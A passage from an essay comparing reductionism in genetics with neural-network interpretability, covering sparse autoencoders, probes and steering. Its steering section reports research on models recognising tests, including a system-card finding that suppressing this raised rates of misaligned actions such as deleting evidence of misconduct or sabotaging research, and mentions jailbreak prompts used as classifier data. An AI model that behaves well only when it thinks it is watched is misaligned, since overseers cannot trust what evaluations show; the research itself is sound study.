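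But the last row of the table is more than a renaming. Units 1 and 2 both respond to positive inputs, so they can contribute different shares of the same output. If a researcher ablates unit 1 in the original network, the output at $x = 2$ falls from 10 to 4. In the network in the last row, it falls only to 8. Unit 1 would therefore seem to matter a lot in the original network and rather little in the other, even though the two compute exactly the same function.

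*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports larger differences of this kind. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained two-unit networks on a simple logical task and then enlarged them without changing what they computed, for example by duplicating units or adding units with zero outgoing weights. They compared the networks by measuring how similar the hidden activations were for each pair of inputs, which does not depend on the order of the units. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity.

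They studied networks with a single hidden layer, and they also found conditions under which the variation disappears. Among the networks that perform the task with the smallest weights, in a precise sense, the pattern can be unique. This is an identity within a domain, much as Lewis proposed. It could be useful if training tends to find such networks, but the general claim that each function has only one internal arrangement still fails.

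### Weak and strong emergence

Some people object to reductionism because they think wholes have *emergent* properties. Whether this conflicts with the ontological claim depends on the kind of emergence they mean. A property is *weakly emergent* if it results from the parts and their interactions, but no single part has it and it is hard to predict without simulating the whole system. It is *strongly emergent* if it is a basic addition to the world, so that even the complete facts about the parts and the laws they obey would leave it out. The philosopher C. D. Broad held a view of this second kind in the 1920s.

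The token claim is compatible with weak emergence, in which nothing is present except the parts and what they do together, but not with strong emergence. Kaiser notes that people usually oppose emergence only to type reduction, and that an organism with emergent properties could still be made entirely of physical things. She is right about what the organism is made of, but the token claim also covers how the parts interact, and a strongly emergent property would be something over and above those interactions.

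If a network had a strongly emergent ability that affected its output, it would produce a number that does not follow from its weights and input. Nobody has reported such an error. This test would miss a property that made no difference to the output, and some philosophers think consciousness is such a property. The test therefore rules out strongly emergent abilities, but not every strongly emergent property.

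Havlík argues that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent because nobody can deduce them from the activity of individual neurons, even in principle. Yet he accepts that a trained network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic. Given the weights and an input, a patient person could calculate the output neuron by neuron. Without doing that calculation, they couldn't tell from the neurons that the network will be good at translation. This is an important limit on what people can know, but it supports weak rather than strong emergence.

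In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) define emergence more strictly than most AI researchers do. AI researchers often call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly as models get larger. On one test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Krakauer and colleagues consider such a jump neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They require a new, simpler description of the system that leaves out most of the detail but still predicts what the system does. Their standard example is fluids. An engineer can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking any molecules.

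They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them to be present. The system may reorganize as it grows, or it may change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. In either case, a new description becomes possible. The system may also use compressed internal representations, develop a new "alphabet" of basic features, or carry abilities over from one task to another.

Language models are a hard case because training adjusts every weight individually to fit an enormous body of text. Water molecules are all alike, so any complex pattern in a fluid must come from their interactions. Training might instead have built a model's abilities piece by piece, almost as if someone had programmed them. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that test scores cannot show whether this happened. They want researchers to look inside the network for a small set of higher-level variables that explain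 or predict its behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations.

One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its activations represented the state of the board, although nobody had shown it the board. Krakauer and colleagues regard this case as promising but incomplete. They consider the evidence that the network uses this representation to predict moves weak, and another study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics", which would make it much less compact than it first seemed.

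Even a clear success would not count against the token claim, because a variable such as "this square is occupied" would still be a pattern in the activations, just as pressure is a pattern in the motion of molecules.

### Where the system ends

To apply the token claim, one has to decide what belongs to the whole. The weights alone do not determine what a language model does. It responds differently to different prompts, and if it can search the web, it may answer the same prompt differently after someone edits a page. Its behaviour supervenes only on a larger system that includes the prompt and whatever its tools return. Similarly, when the peas' wrinkling depended on growing conditions, nobody could predict their shape from their DNA alone.

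This matters when people argue about what deserves credit for an ability. Some researchers attribute many supposedly emergent abilities to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Havlík replies that the prompt is an integral part of the network. He argues that an instruction looks no different from any other input at the level of neurons, so we can't credit the ability to the prompt instead of the model. This doesn't follow, because a lock's pins respond to any piece of metal of the right shape, yet the key isn't thereby part of the lock. We can count the prompt as part of the system or not, as long as we are consistent. If a model can do a task only with worked examples in its prompt, then the model plus the examples has the ability, and the model alone has at most the capacity to acquire it.

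Unlike prompts and tools, training data affect a network's output only through its weights, so once training is over, they make no further difference to what the network does. Some descriptions of the network still depend on them. Similarly, the perfect copy of the El Greco is a forgery, although it matches the original molecule for molecule, because being a forgery depends on who painted the picture. *Generalization* also depends on history, since Krakauer and colleagues define it as success on tasks that differ in kind from those a system has met before. Suppose that two companies end up with identical weights by coincidence, and that only one of them had the test questions in its training data. The two networks would give the same answers to every question, but only the one trained without the test questions would have generalized, and nobody could tell which one that was by examining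 the weights.

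## The methodological claim: research should start from the parts

Methodological reductionism is advice, so we can test it by comparing it with other advice. The strong version is that researchers should always study a system at the lowest level they can reach. Ayala's moderate version is that they should alternate between taking a system apart and putting the results back together.

Hardly anyone follows the strong form strictly. To explain the *lac* operon, for example, a biologist needs the repressor and the DNA, but not the quantum mechanics of the repressor's electrons. In *Reductionism and its heuristics*, the philosopher Wimsatt (2006) argues that researchers should go only as far down as the explanation requires.

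### Decomposition and localization

The best case for starting from the parts rests on two strategies that William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described in their 1993 book *Discovering Complexity*. In *decomposition*, researchers divide a system into parts, study the parts separately and combine the results. In *localization*, they assign something known at a higher level to a particular place or part. Geneticists localized Mendel's factors with increasing precision, first on chromosomes, then in order along each chromosome, then at visible bands, and finally at particular sites in the DNA.

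Localization is valuable mainly because it generates predictions. Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton had little evidence when they proposed in 1902–3 that Mendel's factors are on chromosomes. The philosopher Lindley Darden later listed ten correspondences between factors and chromosomes, but Wimsatt reckoned that only three could have supported the proposal at the time: both stay distinct, both come in pairs, and one member of each pair goes to a pollen or egg cell. Most of the rest were predictions. For example, organisms have more traits than chromosomes, so some factors must share a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. This prediction conflicted with Mendel's rule that different traits are inherited independently, and led to linkage mapping. Wimsatt counted another 43 predictions by the early 1920s.

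However, the predictions went in both directions. Geneticists could use Mendel's ratios to predict features of chromosomes that nobody could yet see under a microscope, and use chromosomes to predict the results of crosses. This history is good evidence for Ayala's alternation, but not for always starting from the parts.

Wimsatt accuses philosophers who recommend methodological reductionism of "wannabe reductionism", because they tell scientists to proceed as if reductionism were correct without explaining what to do in the laboratory or how to build a model. The complaint is fair, since a researcher told only to "study the molecules" would not have known which of a pea's enzymes to purify.

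Wimsatt lists twenty rules of thumb and biases, most of them typical of reductionist research, and explains how each can go wrong. Many of the errors arise because every researcher has to simplify, and a reductionist, who is interested in what goes on inside the system, simplifies its surroundings first. If she also keeps those surroundings constant in her experiments, she will not discover what depends on them. Mendel, for example, worked with 7 of 22 traits, choosing ones that the environment hardly affected. Wimsatt suspects that this choice also excluded traits in which several genes interact, and so made Mendel's model look more general than it was.

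Another error is the one that would make keeping peas round the function of SBEI. By the same reasoning, spark plugs are "sputter suppressors".

Researchers can also swap a hard problem for an easier one and forget they did so. Until the early twentieth century, explaining heredity meant explaining both how traits pass to offspring and how they develop in each organism. Classical geneticists made rapid progress by setting development aside. That was a sensible choice, but it left development unexplained.

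### Choosing the parts of a network

Wimsatt's complaint matters even more for neural networks, because researchers can't study the parts until they decide what the parts are. Neurons and attention heads are easy to identify, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a *direction*, a pattern of activation across many neurons. This works if few features are active at once.

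Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, consider a model that represents a million concepts, with 100 active at a time. In principle, about 920 neurons are enough to recover which concepts are active, and a typical layer has 4,096. But recovery with so few neurons requires a nonlinear method. Reading each concept off as a weighted sum of activations would take about 20,000 neurons.

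A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes a layer's activations $h$, a list of $d$ numbers, and turns them into a much longer list $z$ in which most entries should be zero. It then tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) sets out a standard version:

$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

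Here $\sigma$ is a simple function such as ReLU. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is the strength with which it is present. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \beta\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\beta$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $z$, which penalizes the use of many features.

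Take a layer with two neurons whose activations are (3, 4), and let $\beta = 0.1$. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder can rebuild the activations perfectly at strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If it also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild them perfectly using only that direction at strength 5, for a loss of 0.5. So when this combination is common in the data, training favours a single feature for it. The loss is slightly lower, 0.4975, at strength 4.95, so the penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the feature's strength.

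This loss has no term for what later layers do with $h$, or for concepts that people would recognise. Researchers label each feature afterwards by looking at which texts activate it. They are again replacing a hard problem (what does the network compute?) with an easier one (which few directions add up to its activations?).

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons with SAE features on fidelity and stability. Fidelity is how much of the variation in the activations a set of units can reproduce, and stability is how well one can tell the units apart when several are active together. Neurons had high fidelity, because the activations are the neurons' own values, but low stability. Existing SAE features were easier to tell apart but lost information. One set of large SAEs for the model Gemma2-2B reproduced about 76% of the variation on Wikipedia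 text. The team's own SAE, which uses learned thresholds, reproduced 97% and had nearly perfect stability.

Even these better units did not match human concepts one to one. When Hu and colleagues compared them with an expert-built dictionary of basic meanings, a single meaning usually corresponded to several units in different layers. Their two measures also do not test whether the network uses the units.

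Another option is to divide up the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that SAEs and similar tools describe a network with functions of a different form from its own, which makes the description hard to connect to the network's weights. They write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming activations and writes one pattern out. Only a few pieces should be necessary for any given input, and it should be possible to switch off the others in any combination, including combinations that an algorithm picks to do the most damage.

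They applied this to a language model with 67 million parameters. About 205 of the nearly 10,000 pieces in use were necessary at each position in a text. The pieces they examined in the attention layers were spread across several heads, so heads would have been the wrong parts to start from. One piece responded to the word "it" and another to verbs such as "is", and the two together detected phrases like "it is".

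The decomposition is far from exact. With every piece switched on, the model did as well as the original had after 82% of its training. That figure fell to 27% when the researchers switched off unnecessary pieces at random, and to about 12% or less when they kept only the necessary ones. A long enough search found combinations that ruined the output completely, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every such attack.

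The model is also tiny by current standards. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since decomposed weights in the much larger Qwen-3-8B by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. They did this partly because the weights alone can be divided in more than one way. If so, researchers need a reason beyond the weights themselves to prefer one division into parts.

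### Autoencoders against linear probes

One such reason would be that a decomposition is useful. In a 2025 post, Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with the practical task of detecting that a user wants to do harm.

They compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools. A probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples, and flags the prompt if the sum is high enough. It is a top-down tool that depends on labels, whereas an SAE is trained without them. The DeepMind team therefore expected probes to do well on familiar kinds of prompt. But they thought a classifier built from a few clean SAE features might do better on unfamiliar ones, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns.

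The model was Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests came with *jailbreaks*, wording meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The team also disguised some harmless prompts as harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous-looking text contains. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises absent from training.

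The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Classifier | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Single SAE feature | Much worse, even on the training set | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Near perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

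Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead of the real activations. This probe scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE was discarding some information that mattered.

SAEs did help reveal flaws in the datasets. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts by responding to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar giveaways before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could spot such flaws about as well.

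Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were useful for exploring data and generating hypotheses but unlikely to transform interpretability, and they made basic SAE research a lower priority. Nanda later explained that this test was only one reason for the decision. Other attempts to use SAEs had also failed, their technical flaws were accumulating, and most successes seemed niche or contrived.

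Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed the team's interpretation of the test. He replied that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalize better. Nanda answered that people need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs as a practical tool. Both points seem right. The result is good evidence about which tool to use for this task, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the network's real parts.

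Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept, close to harmful intent as the datasets define it but not the same. A probe fitted to human labels would then match those labels better than an SAE would, but the SAE might be closer to what the model uses. A fairer test would be how well each method predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

The probe's success also does not explain how the model works. It shows that one layer contains information about harmful intent, but not how earlier layers produced it or what later layers do with it. Marks would not count a probe as interpretability if the researcher uses it only to classify prompts.

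Barin-Pacela and colleagues defend decomposition and argue that the SAEs failed because of how they were trained. In experiments with artificial data, where the true features were known, SAEs learned directions that were substantially wrong. When the researchers supplied the right directions, a standard algorithm recovered the features almost perfectly, even in new combinations. On activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, their alternative method, which works out the features afresh for each input, beat probes on the raw activations. On the larger Gemma-2-2B, they report only that it beat a common type of SAE, on all eight datasets. The DeepMind result may therefore be due to a poor method of finding parts, but nobody has yet shown that a better method would beat a linear probe at detecting harmful intent.

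### Starting from the concept

*Representation engineering* takes the top-down approach further, by using a concept's direction to change what a model does as well as to detect the concept. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) apply it to whether a model represents that someone is testing it. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One member of each pair resembled ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). The direction is the average difference between the activations $a$ on the two:

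$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a(x_i^{\text{use}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right)$$

To *steer* the model, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes. A positive multiple pushes the activations towards ordinary use and a negative one towards a test. No step requires knowing what any neuron does.

In all six models they studied, the direction separated real user prompts from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Steering towards "test" also made models remark more often that they were being evaluated. Without steering, however, a prompt's position along the direction barely predicted whether the model would make such a remark. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in most of the models a random direction predicted the remarks about as well. A direction can therefore influence a behaviour when researchers steer along it, even if it doesn't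 account for that behaviour in normal use.

The best-known use of steering against evaluation awareness is in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios that tempted it to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never did, but in over 80% of them it commented that the scenario looked like a test. Its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognising the test. Anthropic then steered the model away from 14 directions related to testing or fiction, one at a time, and each made such comments rarer. Steering away from the most effective directions raised the rate of misaligned actions from 0% to 8–9%, but most directions raised it to between 1% and 5% or not at all.

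Strong steering can damage a model, so Anthropic also tried ten random directions at the same strength as most of the others. None produced a misaligned action. This makes it unlikely that just any large disturbance would have had the same effect, but Anthropic could not rule out that some of the 14 directions mixed awareness of tests with ethical behaviour. Even at its worst, the steered model misbehaved less than its unsteered predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

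The effect also varied from test to test. Misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that suppressing evaluation awareness did not increase self-preservation bias in either of the two steered models.

Both top-down and bottom-up methods deserve credit for the Sonnet 4.5 result. Only four of the 14 directions came from contrasting pairs of prompts, and the other ten were SAE features. Anthropic found four of those ten by looking for features that had become more active on its tests during training, which is the exploratory use of SAEs that the DeepMind team still recommended.

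The experiment was useful even though nobody knew the mechanism. Recognising a test might lead the model to behave strategically, or just remind it of its ethical principles, and the steering results fit both explanations. Anthropic suggested that methods for finding circuits might help explain the effect. It used SAE features together with attribution graphs when it assessed a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another and the output.

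## The epistemic claim in genetics

Steering can change a model's behaviour without explaining it, whereas epistemic reductionists want explanations. Philosophers of biology have debated their claim mostly in connection with genetics, and much depends on whether reductionists promise only explanations or also derivations.

*Theory reduction* would mean proving the general principles of classical genetics, such as Mendel's principle of segregation, from statements of molecular biology. According to Mendel's principle, an organism's two copies of a gene separate when it makes pollen, sperm or egg cells, so each of these cells gets one copy.

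*Explanatory reduction* is the weaker claim that some feature of inheritance, such as how alleles on the same chromosome can become separated, can be explained by what the parts of a cell do. The feature can be a broad pattern or a single fact, and one explanation can succeed while many others are still missing.

But explanatory reduction usually requires more in one respect, because the lower-level things must be parts of the whole. According to Francese and Folguera, Sarkar complained that the standard models of theory reduction leave out this requirement, which he regarded as the basic idea of a reductive explanation.

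### Deducing classical genetics

Nagel set two conditions for reducing one theory to another. The first, *derivability*, is that the laws of the higher-level theory follow logically from the lower-level theory. But "dominant" is not a term of biochemistry, so premises that mention only proteins and DNA won't yield a conclusion about dominance. Nagel's second condition, *connectability*, requires extra premises, usually called bridge principles, that link the terms of the two theories. They need not be equivalences, since a one-way statement such as "any allele with molecular property M is dominant" is sometimes enough for the proof.

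Schaffner adapted this model to genetics. Because the classical laws of inheritance have exceptions, and true premises cannot entail a false conclusion, he proposed to deduce a corrected version of the laws. Hull and another philosopher, Michael Ruse, objected that this might amount to replacing classical genetics rather than reducing it. Schaffner required the two versions to be "strongly analogous" but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, didn't specify how similar that is. He conceded that reduction in his sense is peripheral to what molecular biologists do, but claimed that the deduction is possible in principle and that a completed biochemistry will eventually supply it.

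In 1993 he gave a worked example, a molecular definition of dominance. Suppose that allele *a* consists of DNA sequence α and allele *b* of sequence β. Protein P brings about phenotype A, and protein Q brings about phenotype B. Then *a* is dominant over *b* if and only if all three rows of this table are true:

| DNA in the organism | Protein it leads to | Phenotype |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of α | P | A |
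| Two copies of β | Q | B |
| One copy of each | P | A |

Schaffner concluded that he had expressed the concept of dominance in biochemical terms. The main objection is that his definition covers only one instance of dominance. It names two particular sequences and two particular proteins, so it does not explain what makes other alleles dominant.

Alleles can be dominant for different reasons. The allele for round peas is dominant because one working copy supplies enough of an enzyme. In Huntington's disease, one copy of the disease allele is enough to cause the disease, mainly because the protein it produces is harmful. People with one disease allele and one normal allele make both the harmful protein and the normal one, so we can't tell which allele is dominant from a list of their proteins and have to look at the phenotype.

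Replacing α and β with "some sequence or other", and P and Q with "some protein or other", would make Schaffner's definition cover many more pairs of alleles. But *a* would then count as dominant because one copy of each allele gives the same phenotype as two copies of *a*, which is the classical definition with some proteins added.

Schaffner replied to this type of objection that many individuals can share a DNA sequence, so molecular biology deals with kinds of things and not only with particular cases. That is true, but his critics had not denied it. They had argued that one classical kind corresponds to several molecular kinds, each with its own explanation.

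### Laws that turn into lists

The general form of this argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who was mainly interested in psychology and economics. In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) accepted that every event these sciences describe is a physical event, but denied that their laws must therefore reduce to laws of physics.

His example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. The law is about monetary exchanges, which people have made with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques. Each exchange has a physical description, but a physical description of them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long series of alternatives joined by "or". It would also have to cover every kind of money people could have used but never did, because a law has to hold for possible cases as well as actual ones.

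Not every true physical description picks out a kind that appears in laws. Fodor mentions the property of being transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Many events have this property, but no science has a law about them. He thought the physical description of monetary exchanges would be much the same.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the logic. Take a higher-level law that all S are T:

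$$\forall x\,(Sx \rightarrow Tx)$$

Suppose that S has three possible molecular realizations, so that the bridge principle is

$$\forall x\,(Sx \leftrightarrow (M_1x \vee M_2x \vee M_3x))$$

where ∨ means "or". T also has three realizations, $N_1$, $N_2$ and $N_3$. At the molecular level, there might be three separate laws: $M_1$ leads to $N_3$, $M_2$ leads to $N_1$, and $M_3$ leads to $N_2$. If we translate the original law into molecular terms, we get

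$$\forall x\,((M_1x \vee M_2x \vee M_3x) \rightarrow (N_1x \vee N_2x \vee N_3x))$$

This is true, but it looks more like a list than a law. It even leaves out information that the three molecular laws include, because it would still be true if $M_1$ led to $N_1$ instead of $N_3$.

However, the higher-level law that all S are T still follows from the three molecular laws and the bridge principles for S and T. The argument counts against reductionists who require each bridge principle to be a law connecting one kind with one other kind, a requirement Nagel did not make. The reductionist does lose a single molecular explanation for all the cases.

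Kitcher thought this loss was serious in genetics. Segregation happens because chromosomes pair up and then move apart when a cell divides to make pollen, sperm or eggs. This explanation holds whatever DNA sequences the chromosomes carry. A molecular version would list many different arrangements without showing what they have in common. Kitcher thought that even someone who could follow the whole list, however long, would miss the kind of process that causes segregation.

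Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, gives the best reply. He separates the question of whether lower-level facts can explain a particular event from the question of whether they can explain a higher-level law. In an example he takes from Hilary Putnam, a cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The obvious explanation is geometrical, since the peg's face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Putnam thought that a description of all the molecules in the peg and the board would be a terrible explanation or none at all.

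Sober replies that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. It would be a mistake to say that the peg fits because it is green, since its colour has no effect on whether it fits, but its molecules do. Similarly, if smoking causes cancer, some ingredients of the smoke must be responsible. Different cigarettes might contain different carcinogens, but that would not make the chemistry irrelevant to why a smoker got cancer.

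Kitcher's explanation of segregation is more general than a molecular one, and translating it into molecular terms would not improve it. But reductionists are right that a general explanation can omit differences that matter. A doctor who wants to treat Huntington's disease, for example, needs to know that the disease allele produces a harmful protein, which cannot be inferred from the allele's dominance.

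### One molecule, several effects

One molecule can also have different effects in different places, which is the reverse of multiple realization. Kaiser gives the example of the protein sonic hedgehog, which helps regulate both the growth of digits on limbs and the organization of the brain. It activates different proteins in different parts of the embryo. Classical geneticists already knew that one allele can have different effects in two organisms whose other genes differ.

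Hull argued that this *context dependence* was a problem for reductionism. If the same protein can lead to either of two results, we cannot deduce the result from the protein alone. Defenders of theory reduction replied that we can include the context among the *initial conditions*, the particular facts that go into a deduction along with the laws. Physicists do this whenever they use a cannonball's speed and direction, along with the laws of motion, to work out where it will land.

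The reply is logically sound, but it makes theory reduction much harder to carry out. If some factor missing from the premises could prevent the result, the deduction is invalid. The premises must therefore include everything that makes a causal difference, both inside the organism and in the relevant parts of its environment. They must also describe all of it in molecular terms, because a premise such as "the protein is in a limb bud" would reintroduce the higher level. If ontological reductionism is true, each limb bud has some complete molecular description. But nobody has written one down, and perhaps nobody ever will, so defenders of theory reduction can claim only that a deduction is possible in principle.

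Explanatory reduction can succeed with much less. Suppose a biologist disables one gene in some mice and compares them with mice that are otherwise as similar as possible. If only the first group develops abnormally, the disabled gene explains the difference between the groups. She doesn't have to describe, or even know, everything the groups have in common. If she finds that disabling the gene has a different effect in another tissue, she can expand her explanation to include the part of the context that accounts for this.

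Wimsatt's warning about keeping the surroundings constant also applies here. The philosopher Jason Robert pointed out that although biologists have found many genes that affect development, this does not show that only genes do, or that molecular terms are enough to describe everything else that matters.

### What molecules explain about recombination

The best case for explanatory reduction in genetics may be recombination, the reshuffling of alleles on which linkage analysis depends. Classical geneticists could measure how often recombination separated two alleles, and microscope studies of cells gave them some idea of what chromosomes were doing, but they could not fully explain how or why recombination occurs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarkar argues that molecular biology filled this gap and corrected classical genetics in the process.

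In outline, enzymes cut the DNA of one chromosome and trim the ends so single strands stick out. One of these strands pairs with the matching stretch of DNA on the partner chromosome, base by base, through the same weak hydrogen bonds that help hold the double helix together. The cell then uses the partner's DNA as a template to fill the gap, which leaves the two chromosomes joined. Other enzymes cut the joints, and the chromosomes can separate with their segments exchanged.

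Because the strands pair where their sequences match, chromosomes normally exchange corresponding segments, and neither one loses genes. The mechanism thus explains an assumption of the classical rules. It also explains some exceptions to the classical ratios. If the damaged chromosome has allele *b* and the template has *a*, the repair can turn *b* into *a*, which geneticists call gene conversion. Three of the four cells that result from the division may then carry *a*, where the principle of segregation predicts two.

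The explanation relies on principles about large molecules, such as how they bond and how their shapes fit together, and it accounts for what a whole cell does by what happens to its parts. But it is not a deduction of classical genetics. A geneticist might find a recombination fraction of 0.1 between two loci. That number depends on how often exchanges occur between them, which she cannot work out from the general mechanism.

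The case does not refute Kitcher either. The separation of paired chromosomes is enough to explain why each pollen cell gets one copy of a gene, but to explain how the chromosomes exchange segments so precisely, we have to mention DNA. Francese and Folguera criticise Sarkar for ignoring the difference between explaining particular cases and explaining kinds, which is what biologists usually want to do. The omission matters less here than it would with dominance, because the main steps of recombination are similar in organisms as different as yeast and humans.

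Sarkar himself described a type of question that he thought physics and chemistry could not yet answer. DNA contains the base thymine, but RNA, the working copy that cells make from it, has uracil instead. One such question is why cells use thymine in DNA when they have to spend energy to make it from uracil.

The reason seems to be that cytosine, another base in DNA, easily turns into uracil by accident. Repair enzymes remove the uracil and put cytosine back. If uracil were a normal part of DNA, these enzymes would remove correct bases along with the errors. A strand of RNA is short-lived and the cell makes many copies of it, so errors in it do less harm and thymine would not be worth making.

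This explanation appeals to what thymine is good for, so it depends on natural selection. When Sarkar wrote, nobody could explain natural selection in purely physical or chemical terms. He considered the problem limited, because molecular biologists give such explanations only when they ask about origins. He also thought a physical theory of selection among molecules might solve it.

### Kaiser's three marks

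It is still unclear what makes an explanation reductive. Kaiser examined the explanations biologists give and their complaints about "reductionism". She found that reductive explanations are lower-level and internal, and that they treat parts in isolation.

*Lower-level* means that the explanation mentions only things below the level of what it explains. Those things need not be molecules. A muscle fibre contracts because thick and thin filaments inside it slide past each other. A biologist can explain the contraction in terms of the proteins myosin and actin, or in terms of the filaments and the changing widths of the bands they form. Both explanations are reductive. An ecologist's explanation of a food web is also reductive when it describes which individual organisms eat which others.

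In Kitcher's example of an abnormal limb, the arrangement of cells explains what genes do. A mutation changes the shape of some cells in an embryo, which leaves gaps between cells that are normally next to each other. Certain cells end up too far from the region that secretes a signalling protein, so some of their genes stay switched off. Rosenberg insists, however, that we could describe the gaps in molecular terms.

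An explanation is *internal* if it focuses on the system's own parts and ignores or simplifies the surroundings. For example, a signal from outside can help a cell survive by binding to a receptor on its surface. This starts a chain of reactions that eventually releases proteins that block the cell's self-destruction. A standard textbook describes the reactions inside the cell in detail but treats the signal as an input, without explaining where it came from.

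Protein folding is harder to explain this way. Proteins called chaperones shield the folding chain from the crowded interior of the cell. They help in different ways at different stages, so a biologist cannot treat them as an input that only starts the process.

In her 2012 dissertation, Kaiser called the internal mark typical but not necessary. She counted the explanation of muscle contraction as reductive even though the nerve signal comes from outside the muscle fibre, because the signal consists of molecules and ions, which are at a lower level than the fibre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also draws on her 2015 book, presents all three marks as requirements. The dissertation's version seems better, because living things depend so heavily on their surroundings that requiring the internal mark would exclude many explanations biologists regard as reductive.

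*Parts in isolation* is the least obvious of the three. It must allow an explanation to mention how the parts interact, as well as the properties each part has on its own. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has four subunits, and when one binds oxygen, the others bind it more readily. Biologists explain this by describing how the subunits interact, and Sarkar counts the explanation as reductive. If interactions were excluded, hardly any explanation in biology would count as reductive.

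Kaiser therefore proposes that a reductive explanation may mention relations and interactions between parts, but only those that researchers can discover by studying the parts outside their original system, for example in a test tube. This works well unless the rest of the system substantially changes what the parts do. It may do so in the pea, where wrinkled seeds still have the enzyme that was better at branching starch in the test tube.

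## The epistemic claim in neural networks

Anyone with a network's weights can calculate its output for any input, so in one sense its behaviour already follows from its parts. Biologists cannot do the equivalent for a pea plant. But a calculation with billions of steps, like Kitcher's long molecular list for segregation, can be complete and still not show why the network gave one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers therefore want an account with far fewer pieces than the network has, one that names some components, describes what each contributes, and predicts how altering them will change the network's behaviour.

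### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives a well-known early account of this kind. It examines how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, finishes a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model preferred it to "John" in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences.

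GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A head *attends* to earlier positions in the text by giving each one a weight and copying information mostly from those with large weights. To find the heads that mattered, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activations with those from a sentence with three unrelated names and measured how much this weakened the model's preference for "Mary". Then they looked for the heads that influenced the ones they had found.

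They identified 26 heads in seven groups, three of which perform the main steps. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* detect that the name has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps the *name mover heads* from attending to "John". The name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead and copy that name to the output.

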